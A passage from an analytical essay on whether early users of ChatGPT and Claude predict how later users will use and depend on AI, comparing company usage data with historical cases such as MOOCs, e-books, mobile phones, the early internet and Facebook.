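Among people who were still active, those who had signed up for ChatGPT earlier consistently sent more messages a day, as we would expect if the people who gain most from a technology adopt it first. A forecast based on the first users' behaviour on a given date would have been about right on what later users used ChatGPT for, but too high on how much they used it.

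These results may not describe ChatGPT's first users, because the comparison of purposes counts everyone who joined in the first 19 months as an early user. ChatGPT had more than 100 million weekly users after its first year, so the students who arrived in December 2022 were a small part of that group and could have behaved quite differently without changing its average much.

The kind of request people make of a chatbot matters more for dependence than whether they are at work, because handing over a task is closer to reliance than asking a question. In July 2024, requests for a finished product and requests for information each made up about 46 percent of messages. A year later, requests for a finished product had fallen to about 35 percent and requests for information had risen to about 52 percent. But total messages had grown more than fivefold, so people were handing over more than three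 times as many tasks. About two thirds of writing requests were for work on text the user had supplied, such as editing or translating it, which is a milder form of reliance than having ChatGPT write from scratch.

### Better models or more practice

Chatterji and colleagues say that people in every sign-up group came to send more messages because the models improved and because people slowly discovered new uses for what the models could already do.

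These reasons have different implications for the forecast. If practice explains the growth, early adopters are ahead, and someone who joined in 2025 may do in 2028 what the first users do now. Altman's smartphone comparison depends on this. But if better models explain it, newcomers benefit as soon as they sign up, so early adopters are not ahead of them.

Usage records can't fully separate the effects of practice from those of product improvements, because the time since someone signed up always equals the current date minus the sign-up date. The same problem arises with age, birth year and calendar year. But some changes were too sudden to come from practice. Image requests jumped when OpenAI released a new image generator in the spring of 2025, then settled above their old level. The first users' renewed interest in late 2024 also looks more like a response to a better product, since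 people rarely need two years to learn what to use a chatbot for.

The shift towards personal questions doesn't seem to come from practice either. Newcomers started with a larger share of personal questions than existing users had a year earlier. If users had needed experience to make the shift, the two shares would have been roughly equal.

Practice has more support as an explanation of how much people use chatbots and how many kinds of task they try. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first, and have tried twice as many kinds of task. The sample covers accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, with activity recorded until the end of May. Only people who joined by the end of November had been there for six months, so the result depends on about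 six weeks of sign-ups. The count of tasks is also cumulative, so it can't fall, and one poem in December still counts in May. In April OpenAI released a new version of its image tool, which would have added a kind of task for many people regardless of their experience.

Workers also seem to be finding new uses. OpenAI's *How workers are unlocking new ways of working* (2026) covers people who use ChatGPT for tasks outside their usual occupation. According to 东方财富网's *OpenAI研究* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, such tasks made up 13.1 percent of the AI work of about 6,200 American users in April and 25.9 percent in July. The sample included only users whom OpenAI could follow throughout, so the increase is weak evidence about workers who tried ChatGPT and gave it up.

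### The figures for 2026

OpenAI now publishes regular figures on ChatGPT use under the name Signals. Its October 2026 release covers July 2024 to September 2026 and classifies messages with the instructions from the 2025 study, but it isn't quite a direct continuation of that study. Rijo (2026) notes in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 to a million messages and recalculated the earlier months. In the new series, 48.4 percent of messages were unrelated to work in July 2024, whereas the 2025 study had found 53 percent for June 2024.

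Within the new series, the share of ChatGPT use that was for work fell by 19 points between July 2024 and September 2026. Comparing the study's non-work share of 73 percent for June 2025 with the new series' 67.8 percent for September 2026 would instead suggest that the work share had risen. Southern (2026) notes a similar discrepancy in *ChatGPT Data* for requests for information, which have risen by less in the new data than in the old.

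Sample size can't explain a gap of nearly 5 points. Even with the 100,000 messages a month sampled in OpenAI's first Signals release, the margin of error is only about 0.3 points. Part of the gap may arise because the two sources include different users. The 2025 study removed people who had said they were under 18, whereas Signals includes only accounts with a declared age of at least 18, so it also excludes everyone who gave no age.

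The comparisons in this table, from *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026), use only figures from the new series.

| Share of messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Related to work | 51.6% | 32.2% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, mathematics and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
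| From users aged 18 to 24 | 39.3% | 30.6% |
| From users aged 65 and over | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| From users with typically feminine names | 42.2% | 51.8% |

Changes in the age and sex of users can't account for the decline in work and writing. In the 2025 study, work made up a larger share of messages among older users than among those under 26, except for people over 65, and users with feminine names were more likely to ask for help with writing. Both groups have since grown as a share of users, which should have raised the shares of work and writing, but both fell sharply. People of a given age and sex must therefore be asking for different things than they did in 2024. Chatterji and colleagues had already found the work share falling in every age group.

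OpenAI's figures on age also show use spreading beyond the young. *From asking to doing* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that people aged 35 and over sent a larger share of messages than a year before in almost every country, and that their share grew by more than 10 percentage points in France and Czechia. OpenAI gives the typical rise as "5%", which could mean 5 percentage points or 5 percent of the earlier share. Percentage points are more likely, because in Thrive Agency (2026), a marketing firm's copy of earlier Signals tables, the share sent by people over 35 rises from 27 percent in April 2025 to 34 percent in March 2026. People over 35 still send far fewer messages than their numbers would predict, since they make up most of the world's adults.

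The same tables allow a rough test of whether young and older people use ChatGPT for different things, by comparing each group's share of different kinds of message. In March 2026, people aged 18 to 24 sent 30 percent of all messages. Their share was 33 percent for technical help, 30 percent for writing, 29 percent for seeking information and 25 percent for images and other media. Altman had said that older people use ChatGPT as a replacement for Google, and the tables support this slightly, since people aged 65 and over sent 2.4 percent of all messages and 2.8 percent of those seeking information. These differences are small, so they give little support to a forecast that treats the young as a different kind of user.

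This is some of the best evidence for the fourth premise, though the categories are broad. "Practical guidance" includes both a student being tutored in chemistry and a pensioner planning knee exercises, who could come to depend on ChatGPT in quite different ways. There is no separate category for asking a chatbot before every life decision. In the 2025 study, 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, but a long account of someone's troubles that ended in a request for advice might have counted as practical guidance.

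### Claude's longer-standing users

Anthropic's March 2026 report puts more weight on newcomers in explaining how the use of Claude has changed. It describes a standard adoption curve, in which early adopters favour specific, valuable uses such as coding and later adopters bring a much wider range of tasks. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on the Claude.ai website fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations, while personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent. Anthropic also estimated what American workers earn for the kinds of task people brought to Claude. The average fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour, largely because users asked more simple questions, such as about the weather, and did more of their coding through other Anthropic products.

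The school calendar exaggerates the growth in personal use, because when students use chatbots less for coursework, other uses make up a larger share of conversations. Excluding coursework, personal use rose from 43 to 48 percent of the remaining conversations.

People who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than newer users to use Claude for work. AI research and startup fundraising were among the requests with the most experienced users, while writing haikus and suggesting party food were among those with the least experienced. Personal matters made up 38 percent of conversations for people who had signed up a year earlier, compared with 44 percent for the newest users.

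Newcomers to Claude differ from earlier users in the same direction as on ChatGPT, but the earlier users have probably changed too. In February, people who had used Claude for a year had a larger share of personal conversations than the average user had in November, and the holidays seem unlikely to explain the whole difference.

One of Anthropic's comparisons bears on the first premise. The longer-standing users were much less likely to give Claude an instruction and leave it to finish the job, and more likely to work through a task with it step by step. If experience made people dependent, one might expect them to hand over more as time went on. Their conversations also succeeded more often, by about 5 percentage points, or about 3 when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task. (Claude itself judged which conversations had succeeded.)

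Anthropic suggests that people may learn to use Claude better with practice, but it also warns that early adopters were self-selected. Programmers may have joined first and been good at using Claude from the start. A single week of data from February can't show whether early adopters improved or were always different from later users.

### Early adopters in other countries

Early users also vary between countries. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) covers 54,841 people in 227 countries and territories who used Microsoft's free Bing Copilot chatbot between April and September 2024. The sample includes at most 250 people per country and up to 20 conversations from each person. A language model sorted the conversations into schooling, paid work, housework, personal care and leisure.

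Schooling was the most common purpose in most countries, especially poor ones. A country's income per person had a correlation of −0.64 with schooling's share of use and 0.69 with leisure's. A correlation of 1 would mean that countries ranked in the same order by income and by use, and −1 would mean that the orders were exactly reversed. Paid work was also somewhat more common in poorer countries. American students are therefore a doubtful guide even to early adopters in other countries.

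The pattern has at least two possible causes. People in poorer countries may need different things from a chatbot, in which case the differences could last. Or those countries may have been at an earlier stage of adoption, when the few users were mostly students and professionals, and leisure use would follow as others joined. Anthropic found that Claude users in some poorer countries do more complex work than users in rich ones, and it favours the second explanation for its own data. Six months of data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

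Language is another reason to expect later users to differ from early ones. Daepp and Slaughter found that people in many Asian and African countries used English with chatbots far more than one would expect from the number of English speakers there, especially where chatbots handled the local languages badly. The early adopters were people who could manage in English. As the models improve in Swahili or Burmese, they will reach people with different schooling and jobs.

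The purpose assigned to each conversation is uncertain, since two human reviewers who labelled the same conversations agreed only 70 percent of the time. Most users also had more than one purpose. About 68 percent had at least one leisure conversation and 58 percent had at least one about schooling, so many of those counted as students also asked about games or films.

### Who is missing from the records

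An invented example shows how much the absence of people who have left Claude could distort Anthropic's comparison. Suppose 100 people join, 30 to write code and 70 to ask everyday questions. Over a year, 10 of the coders and 50 of the others leave. Half of the 40 who remain are coders, up from 30 percent, although nobody has changed habits. If 30 percent of this year's newcomers are also coders, the people who stayed will seem to have taken up coding through experience. If people also leave because they got poor answers, the remaining group will look more skilled than the original group did at the start.

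The ChatGPT study has a milder form of the problem, because it divided each sign-up group's messages by the number of members who were still active that week. If half of a group sends one message a day and the other half sends nine, the average is five. That average rises when some of the light users leave, even if nobody sends more messages. But departures can't raise a group's total messages, and the first group's total reached a new high in 2025, so some of its members must have been using ChatGPT more.

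Other studies deliberately exclude such people. OpenAI's figures on the first six months leave out anyone who sent nothing in the 28 days after signing up. Daepp and Slaughter dropped everyone with fewer than five conversations because they wanted to study people who had adopted the chatbot. These choices are sensible for their purposes, but a forecaster who wants to know what share of early adopters will still be using AI in ten years needs data on the people who stopped.

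Each company also has data only on its own product. If someone switches from ChatGPT to Claude after three years of daily use, OpenAI's records show a user who quit and Anthropic's show a new one. Many of Anthropic's new users in February may have been such people, which makes time since sign-up a poor measure of experience with AI.

Work use is particularly hard to track. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), the figures exclude accounts that organisations manage and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so they probably understate business and technical use. When an employer buys ChatGPT for its staff, their work messages are no longer counted in the consumer data, so the measured share of work use falls even if the staff use ChatGPT as before. Chatterji and colleagues suspect that programming has similarly moved out of the data and into specialised tools.

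This is unlikely to explain the whole decline in the work share up to 2025. To keep the share at its 2024 level of 47 percent, people would have had to send almost a billion more work messages a day through the missing channels in June 2025 than a year earlier, which is more than all the work messages on ChatGPT's personal plans. It may well explain most of the fall for programming, though. If so, anyone relying on consumer records would wrongly conclude that people were using AI less for code at a time when they were handing more of their coding over to it.

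The records also leave out minors, except those who gave a false age. Gallup found that American school pupils were more likely than young adults to use AI every week, so OpenAI's published figures omit one of the groups that uses AI most. Someone who was 12 when ChatGPT came out will turn 18 by the end of 2028, and will then appear in the data as a new adult user with habits formed over up to six years.

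## Past technologies whose early users misled forecasters

People who were 12 when ChatGPT came out will not turn 30 until 2040, so evidence of how AI has affected them by that age is many years away. Older technologies can be studied now, because many have already spread from their first users to everyone else, or failed to. Forecasters who watched those first users sometimes greatly overestimated or underestimated how many people would follow. Others were about right on the numbers but wrong about how people would use the technology or how it would affect them.

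### Online courses

In 2012 several companies began offering free online university courses that anyone could take. Some of these massive open online courses, or MOOCs, attracted more than 100,000 people. Sebastian Thrun, who had taught one at Stanford before founding the MOOC company Udacity, told Wired that year that in 50 years only ten institutions in the world would deliver higher education. Daphne Koller, a co-founder of the rival company Coursera, planned to enroll people who had no access to a university and sell certificates to some of them.

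Most of the first MOOC students already had access to a university. Kolowich (2012), in *Who Takes MOOCs?*, reported on a survey answered by 14,045 people taking Coursera's machine learning course. Half of them worked in the tech industry, and nearly a third were graduate or undergraduate students. A machine learning course attracts programmers, but Christensen, Steinmetz and colleagues (2013), in *The MOOC Phenomenon*, found much the same across many subjects at the University of Pennsylvania. According to Price (2013), in *Who Are They?*, 34,779 people on 24 courses replied to the Pennsylvania survey. More than 80 percent of them had a degree, and 44 percent had some graduate education.

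Koller's plan still had some support. The Norwegian government's *MOOC participants* describes data on nearly 850,000 participants in courses from Harvard and MIT. The most typical participant was a man of 26 or older with a bachelor's degree, but fewer than one in three fitted that description. An optimist could hope that many more people like the others would follow.

*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined every course that Harvard and MIT had run on edX up to May 2018, covering 12.67 million registrations by 5.63 million learners.

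| Year of first course | New learners | Registered for another course the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 192,000 | 38% |
| 2013–14 | 756,000 | 27% |
| 2014–15 | 631,000 | 23% |
| 2015–16 | 1,109,000 | 12% |
| 2016–17 | 531,000 | 10% |

(The article's text gives the last figure as 7 percent, but the underlying counts give 10 percent.) A forecaster who assumed that later students would return as often as the first ones would have been wrong by a factor of almost four. Some people may have learned what they wanted from a single course, but 52 percent of registrants never opened the course material. Completion rates didn't improve in six years.

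Nearly all the growth and later decline in online course registrations came from the world's richest countries. Harvard Magazine's *Will future online education become limited to professional degrees?* (2019) notes that more than 80 percent of learners lived in countries that the United Nations rates high or very high on human development. The share from countries rated very high rose from 59 to 66 percent between the first year and the second, when the courses were becoming famous.

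The forecast wrongly assumed that people would keep the habit and that it would spread to most others. The optimists had looked at how many people signed up, but not closely enough at who they were. The first users didn't really mislead anyone, because the surveys of 2012 and 2013 described the eventual customers rather well. By 2018 Coursera, edX and Udacity were all helping universities sell online master's degrees, mostly to professionals who had studied before.

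Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente described online course growth as stagnant a little too early. Sign-ups jumped during the pandemic, and by the end of 2024 Coursera counted more than 160 million registered learners. But registration is a weak sign of learning, and online courses have not replaced universities.

### E-books

Amazon released its Kindle e-reader in 2007. American e-book sales rose by 1,260 percent between 2008 and 2010, according to The New York Times. In August 2010 Nicholas Negroponte, the founder of MIT's Media Lab, said the physical book would be dead in five years. Some analysts expected e-books to outsell print by 2015.

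Early users of e-books read more than other readers. In a December 2011 Pew Research Center survey of Americans, e-book readers reported finishing an average of 24 books in the previous year, compared with 15 for other readers. A device that holds hundreds of books and saves a little money on each is very useful to someone who reads two a month. Someone who reads three paperbacks a year on holiday may never save enough to cover the device's price, and has less reason to mind the weight of paper books.

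E-books are a case of selection on gains, as in the example of the tool that saves some people ten hours a week and others one. The share of American adults who had read an e-book in the past year rose from 17 percent at the end of 2011 to 28 percent in early 2014, then stayed at 28 percent in 2016 and was 30 percent in 2021. The New York Times reported in 2015 that e-books made up about a fifth of publishers' sales, roughly the same share as in the previous several years.

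E-book growth probably levelled off only partly because heavy readers had already taken up e-books. Large publishers regained control of their e-book prices around 2014 and raised them, and publishers' sales figures miss many of the self-published novels that Amazon sells cheaply. But Pew's surveys, which include those novels, also show the levelling off. The third premise failed because adoption levelled off far below what the early growth suggested. The fourth failed because most people who took up e-books kept reading on paper as well, and only about one reader in twenty had switched entirely by 2014.

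### Nine hundred thousand mobile phones

Perhaps the best-known bad forecast about a consumer technology is that the United States would have 900,000 mobile phone subscribers in 2000. The actual number was about 109 million. In the usual story, the telephone company AT&T commissioned the forecast from the consultancy McKinsey, believed it, and gave up on mobile phones.

Accounts of the forecast disagree about who made it. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* credits McKinsey, in 1980, with a figure for the United States. So What?'s *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* (2024), a newsletter, also names McKinsey but applies the figure to the whole world, as The Economist had done in 1999. In the mid-1990s, the marketing professors Sheth and Sisodia attributed it to AT&T's own Bell Labs. According to WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History*, it came from projections that AT&T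 had filed with the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC). None of them reproduces the original document or cites one that a reader could look up. Some such figure probably existed, but its author and the territory it covered remain unconfirmed.

The claim that the forecast drove AT&T out of the business is even weaker. AT&T gave its mobile licences to its regional companies when the government broke it up in 1984. Gregson, in *Breaking Ma Bell*, calls the reason "urban legend". Some people in the industry say that AT&T believed the low forecasts, others that it was preparing to compete elsewhere, and others that it assumed the government would not let it keep the licences. The same forecast drew Craig McCaw, who owned a small cable television company, into the business. By WINLAB's account, he came across AT&T's projections in 1981, decided that mobile phones had a better future than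 cable, and later used AT&T's data to persuade banks to lend him money for licences.

Better-documented forecasts were also far too low.

| Who forecast, and when | Forecast for the United States | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Motorola, 1980 | 207,399 phones in ten large markets in 2000 | About 109 million users nationwide |
| A marketing director at Telephone and Data Systems, 1984 | Over 2 million subscribers by 2000 | About 109 million |
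| Many early analysts | Fewer than 1 million subscribers by 1990 | 1 million in October 1987 |
| Analysts, 1993 | 25 million subscribers by 1997 | About 50 million |

Time's *Shocker* cites a trade magazine for Motorola's figure. Comparing ten cities with the whole country exaggerates the error, and it isn't clear whether Motorola meant sales or subscribers, but the forecast was wrong either way. The other figures come from two RCR Wireless articles, *25 YEARS* (2008) and *15 Years of Cellular Service Shows What Has Changed and What Hasn't* (1999), and the later counts come from Gregson's *Cellular licenses*. In 1993, forecasters had ten years of data and still predicted only half the true number for four years later. This is consistent with a tendency to expect growth to flatten too soon when fitting curves to short data series.

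The first customers explain much of the error in early mobile phone forecasts. A handset cost about $3,000 and service more than $100 a month, so the customers were people whose time was valuable and who spent much of it driving. AT&T saw the technology as a better car phone, and according to IEEE's *Calling on the Road* (2025), most American mobile phones were car phones until the mid-1990s. Even Motorola's engineers, who showed reporters a hand-held phone in 1973, didn't expect many consumers to want one. Invention & Technology's *Hold The Phone* describes the demonstration as "basically a stunt" to stop the FCC from granting AT&T a monopoly.

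The number of early users was also a poor measure of demand. AT&T had offered car phones since 1946, but each city had only a handful of radio channels, which limited the number of subscribers. American Heritage's *Cell Phone Revolution* describes waiting lists wherever the service was available.

According to Sheth and Sisodia, a hand-held phone that had cost about $4,000 a decade earlier cost less than $100 by the mid-1990s, and many companies gave phones away with a contract. In 1988, 71 percent of the phones sold went to business users and 25 percent to personal users. By 1994, personal users made up 46.7 percent of customers and business users 45.6 percent. The average monthly bill fell from $197 in 1985 to about $70. Early users therefore led forecasters to underestimate the number of customers and overestimate how much each would spend.

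Forecasters wrongly assumed that demand for mobile phones would stay limited to what it was at the first price. Asking people who did not yet have the product worked better. In 1991 AT&T interviewed more than 1,000 prospective customers and found that over half of the households were interested in wireless service, most of them in a cheap, basic version. AT&T had screened the people it interviewed, and their interest did not commit them to buying, but the survey came much closer to predicting eventual adoption than any count of car phones.

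### The telephone as a business tool

The ordinary telephone had gone through a similar change seventy years earlier, when the industry misjudged what people would use it for more than how widely it would spread. The sociologist Claude Fischer tells the story in *America Calling* (1992), a history of the telephone in the United States up to 1940. The first subscribers were mostly businesses, doctors and pharmacists. Many of the men who ran the industry had come from the telegraph, which people used for short, important messages, and they expected people to use the telephone the same way. For decades they advertised it to households as a way of ordering groceries, calling the doctor and managing servants.

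Households used the telephone for conversation as well as business. In 1909 a telephone manager in Seattle listened in on a sample of calls through a residential exchange. About 20 percent were orders to shops and other businesses, another 20 percent were calls from home to the subscriber's own business, and 15 percent were social invitations. The manager classed 30 percent as idle gossip and wanted to reduce it. Companies had a practical reason to discourage chatting, because many customers paid a flat rate and shared a line with their neighbours, so a long call brought in no extra money and kept others waiting. The industry did not begin to advertise conversation with friends and family as a reason to have a telephone until the late 1920s.

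The fourth premise failed for the telephone because later users didn't use it as the first ones had. As with online courses, the evidence was available early to anyone who looked at the right people. The Seattle manager had this evidence but treated it as a problem to correct. ChatGPT's users similarly shifted from work towards personal matters, and OpenAI's records showed the change within a year or two.

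Fischer's history also gives reason for caution about the third premise. American farmers took to the telephone eagerly, often stringing their own lines when the big companies ignored them. By 1920 about 39 percent of farms had a telephone, a larger share than among other households, but by 1940 only 25 percent did. The Depression made the bills hard to pay, and the lines that farmers had built themselves were wearing out. A forecaster in 1920 would have had no reason to expect telephone ownership to fall over the next twenty years in one of the most enthusiastic groups.

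### Loneliness on the early internet

In the 1990s researchers began asking whether the internet was bad for its users. The study that attracted the most attention was *Internet paradox* (1998), by Robert Kraut, Sara Kiesler and colleagues on the HomeNet project at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. They gave computers and free internet accounts to local families who were new to the internet, recorded how much the families used them, and questioned the families before they started and again after a year or two.

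People who used the internet more later talked slightly less with their families and had slightly smaller social circles, and their loneliness and depression scores rose slightly. The researchers called this a paradox because people had mainly used the internet to communicate, and communicating usually makes people happier. The New York Times ran the story on its front page under the headline "Sad, Lonely World Discovered in Cyberspace", and The Christian Science Monitor collected other headlines, including "Net Growth Fuels Depression".

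The effects were small. According to ABC-CLIO, participants' circles of nearby friends and acquaintances shrank on average from 24 people to 23. The New York Times reported that depression rose by about 1 percent of the scale for each weekly hour online. The study was also small. It began with 256 people in 93 families, and the published results cover 169 people in 73 households, according to a critique from Harvard's Belfer Center. No comparison group went without the internet, so the researchers could not tell how much the participants' lives would have changed anyway. Some were teenagers finishing high school, whose social circles tend to shrink at that age regardless of internet use.

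*Internet Paradox Revisited* (2002) reported on 208 of the original participants after three years. Most of the harmful effects had gone, though heavier users still reported more stress. The researchers also followed 406 recent buyers of a computer or television in 1998 and 1999. Among them, using the internet was generally associated with more communication, more social involvement and greater well-being. The gains were larger for outgoing people and those with plenty of support, while introverts and people with little support tended to do worse.

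Kraut's explanation, in Carnegie Mellon News' *New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful* (2001), was that the internet had become "a better place to be and live" than it was in 1995. Back then, few of a Pittsburgh family's friends and relatives were online, so the family often spent its time on the internet with strangers. By 1998 many more of those friends and relatives had email addresses. The researchers also suggested that people had learned to use the internet more sensibly.

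The second sample helps to choose between these explanations. If people needed years of practice to avoid the harm, the newcomers of 1998 should have suffered as those of 1995 had, but in general they did not. A better internet with more friends on it explains that more easily. However, the later group had chosen to buy a computer, while the earlier group had received one from a university, and this could also have affected the results. Chance could account for part of the original result too, although *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) still described the first effects as "small but reliable".

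Other researchers found benefits even at the time. In Shaw and Gant's *In Defense of the Internet*, participants held five online chats with an anonymous partner, and their loneliness and depression fell over the sessions. The chats were much shorter and more pleasant than two years of ordinary use, so the result does not refute HomeNet, but it shows how much the effects of internet use depended on what people did online and with whom.

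Anyone who used HomeNet in 1998 to forecast that the internet would make society lonelier would have relied on the second and fourth premises, that the effects on the first users would last and that later users would experience the same effects. The follow-up's findings contradict both premises for the internet of that period. They don't show how social media, a different product, later affected teenagers. Later studies could also revise the findings on early chatbot users, in either direction. The four-week ChatGPT trial, for example, covered one year's version of the product and people whose friends mostly weren't using it with them.

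### Counting internet addicts

While Kraut's team was installing computers, the psychologist Kimberly Young was looking for people who couldn't stop using the internet. She adapted eight questions from the criteria for pathological gambling and classed anyone who answered yes to at least five as dependent. In her main analysis, published in 1998, 396 of the 496 people met this test. They spent an average of 38.5 hours a week online for pleasure or personal reasons, compared with 4.9 hours for the rest. Young noted that nearly 12 million more Americans planned to go online within a year, and warned that the internet might pose a clinical threat.

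She recruited her subjects through newspaper advertisements, campus leaflets and online support groups for internet addiction, so her figure of four out of five cannot be generalised to all internet users. Surveys of students, who then had some of the fastest free connections in the country, produced lower figures.

| Survey | Students | Rule for a problem | Share with a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
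| Scherer, 1997 | 531 at one Texas university | At least three symptoms adapted from substance dependence | 13% |
| Morahan-Martin and Schumacher, 2000 | 277 internet users | At least four of 13 symptoms | 8% |
| Anderson, 2001 | About 1,300 at eight institutions | At least three symptoms adapted from substance dependence | 10% of those who used the internet |

These percentages deserve the same doubts as those from the AI dependence scales that came later.

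In 2006 Elias Aboujaoude and colleagues published a telephone survey of 2,513 American adults. Between 0.3 and 0.7 percent used the internet compulsively, depending on how strictly the survey defined it. This suggests that a forecaster who applied the student surveys' rate of 10 percent to the whole country would have greatly overestimated how many people would use the internet compulsively. The difference doesn't show that the rate fell, because the 2006 survey used stricter definitions and its respondents were older.

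By contrast, about 14 percent of adults in the same survey found it hard to stay away from the internet for several days at a time. Today that would be hard for most people in rich countries, mainly because they need the internet for their jobs, their banks and their children's schools, not because they crave it. The early researchers measured craving, which stayed rare, but didn't ask about this practical dependence, which became nearly universal. In their defence, a small minority does seem to have a serious problem, and the World Health Organization added gaming disorder to its classification of diseases in 2019.

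### People who gave up the internet

Surveys of internet users could not include people who had stopped using it. James Katz and Philip Aspden looked for these people in a national telephone survey of some 2,500 Americans in October 1995. They found about as many former users as current ones, each roughly 8 percent of adults. Teenagers were more likely to have stopped than people over 20. Older people who stopped tended to complain about cost and difficulty, while younger ones had more often lost access or interest.

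"They came, they surfed, they went back to the beach", a 2002 chapter by the sociologist Sally Wyatt and colleagues, separated two groups of people who had stopped using the internet. Some had left by choice, because it bored them or they had better ways of doing things. Others had lost a free account, as a student might on graduating from university, or could no longer pay. Counting both groups as having rejected the internet would have made it look less attractive than it was.

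Pew Research Center found in 2003 that 42 percent of American adults did not use the internet, and that 17 percent of those non-users, or about 7 percent of all adults, had previously used it. Between 27 and 44 percent of current users, depending on how Pew asked, had once gone offline for an extended period.

The internet spread even though, by 1995, half of the people who had tried it had left. A forecaster who knew this might reasonably have called it a fad. Cheaper computers, easier software and wider access later removed the reasons most of these people had for leaving, and others returned once their employers and relatives were online. The second premise, that early users will keep their habits, was therefore false for a large share of them. Someone who stops using a chatbot this year, after leaving college or finding its answers poor, may also return.

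The people who kept using the internet were not typical either. *The Internet, 1995-2000* summarises research which found that users were more likely to be male, young, white, educated and well off. By about 2000, American surveys no longer found that men were more likely than women to be users.

### Facebook and the personal computer

Facebook is the strongest example in favour of treating students as a preview of the wider public. Mark Zuckerberg launched it for Harvard students in February 2004, then opened it to other colleges, to high school pupils in 2005 and to everyone over 12 in September 2006. By the autumn of 2005, about 85 percent of students at the colleges it covered had a profile, and most of those logged in every day. A forecaster who predicted from this that their parents would join too would have been largely right, though the prediction would have seemed rash at the time.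 In 2021, Pew Research Center found that 69 percent of American adults used Facebook, including 73 percent of those aged 50 to 64.

The third premise held about as well as it ever does. The fourth held in part, because older people also came to post photographs and follow their friends' news. But they did so among relatives, neighbours and local groups, and had no use for a list of classmates. The second premise held less well, at least for the young people who came later. In Pew's surveys of American teenagers, the share using Facebook fell from 71 percent in 2014–15 to 32 percent in 2022. Young people took up Facebook before their elders and then largely moved to other products, as teenage bloggers had done earlier.

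The early users of personal computers were hobbyists. The Altair 8800, which appeared on the cover of Popular Electronics in January 1975, was a computer they could build from a kit for about $400. It had no screen or keyboard, and its owner programmed it by flipping switches. The manufacturer hoped to sell a few hundred but received thousands of orders within months. That spring enthusiasts near Stanford founded the Homebrew Computer Club, where Steve Wozniak showed the machine that became the first Apple computer. Bill Gates and Paul Allen wrote a programming language for the Altair, founded Microsoft to sell it, and soon aimed to put a computer on every desk and in every home.

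They had a commercial interest in that forecast, but it came true, which is a reason not to discount Altman's expectations too heavily. It took years, though, as US Census Bureau figures show that 8 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 23 percent in 1993 and 51 percent in 2000.

Hobbyists were right about how many people would want a computer, but their own reasons for wanting one were a poor guide to other people's. They enjoyed the machine itself, and many assumed that owning a computer would mean programming it. Most later owners never wrote a program. They bought computers to type letters, keep accounts, play games and eventually go online, using other people's software. Although the hobbyists were lead users in von Hippel's sense, the fourth premise was mostly false.

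### How often such forecasts come true

These cases include both successes and failures, but counting them would not give a reliable success rate, because they were chosen for being famous. Technologies become famous by spreading everywhere or by failing after a lot of publicity. Those that had a few devoted users and quietly disappeared have left hardly any accounts.

Two of Facebook's competitors, Campus Network and Yik Yak, shut down even though their early student users would have looked to a forecaster much like Facebook's. A Columbia University student built the first version of Campus Network for his campus before Facebook arrived there. It had several features that Facebook lacked at the time and later opened to other colleges, but it closed in 2006. Yik Yak, an app for anonymous local messages, spread quickly through American colleges in 2014 and shut down in 2017. Other people later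 revived it on a smaller scale.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 products had an enthusiastic following among students and 20 of them went on to reach most of the population. A historian who studies only those 20 will find keen students at the start of every one, and may conclude that students are an excellent guide. But a forecaster needs to know what share of all products with keen students succeed, which here is 20 percent. Calculating that share requires counting all 100 products, including the 80 that didn't spread as widely. A columnist who collects only embarrassing predictions makes the opposite mistake, and may conclude that early users are no guide at all.

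Leaving out failures can greatly change a study's results. Earlier marketing studies, based largely on firms that still existed, had found that the first company to enter a market held an average share of about 30 percent. In 1993 Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used old newspapers and magazines to trace the true pioneers of 50 product categories. Nearly half had failed, and their average share was about 10 percent.

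People can also remember forecasts as more accurate than they were. Marty Cooper, who led the work on Motorola's hand-held phone, told RCR Wireless in 1999 that he had predicted that more than half of mobile phones would be portable within five years of the commercial launch. He said people laughed, but it happened much sooner. According to IEEE, it took more than ten years.

Several researchers have avoided these problems by scoring complete sets of old forecasts. Steven Schnaars and Conrad Berenson examined about 90 predictions of growth markets published in Business Week, Fortune and The Wall Street Journal between 1960 and 1979, and judged that a little more than half had failed. In *Megamistakes* (1989), Schnaars mainly blamed the forecasters' fascination with technology, which led them to expect people to pay for things they had little use for.

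In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they considered very likely in the last third of the century. Richard Albright (2002) found that fewer than half had arrived in time, but about 80 percent of those in computing and communications had. The list allowed for two-way pocket phones thirteen years before Motorola's forecast for ten cities. Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti (2018) had experts grade forecasts of military technology made about 20 to 30 years earlier, and the average score was 0.76, where 1 is fully accurate.

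These rates vary so much partly because the studies covered different kinds of forecast. Kahn and Wiener predicted what engineers would be able to build, and the long, steady improvement of electronics made such predictions easier in computing than in most fields. The journalists in Schnaars's study predicted what people would buy, and did worse. Forecasting how heavily people will rely on something is probably harder still. None of the three studies grouped its forecasts by whether they were based on the behaviour of early users.

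The study of American convenience stores by Anderson and colleagues comes closest to a fair test of whether early sales predict a product's survival, because it had records of failures as well as successes. Early sales alone barely improved their predictions. A fair test for technologies would need a list of products drawn up while only enthusiasts had them, and a record of what became of each one. Somebody could start that list for AI now, with separate entries for companions, agents and advice on life decisions.

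## How a society can depend on AI beyond its members' habits

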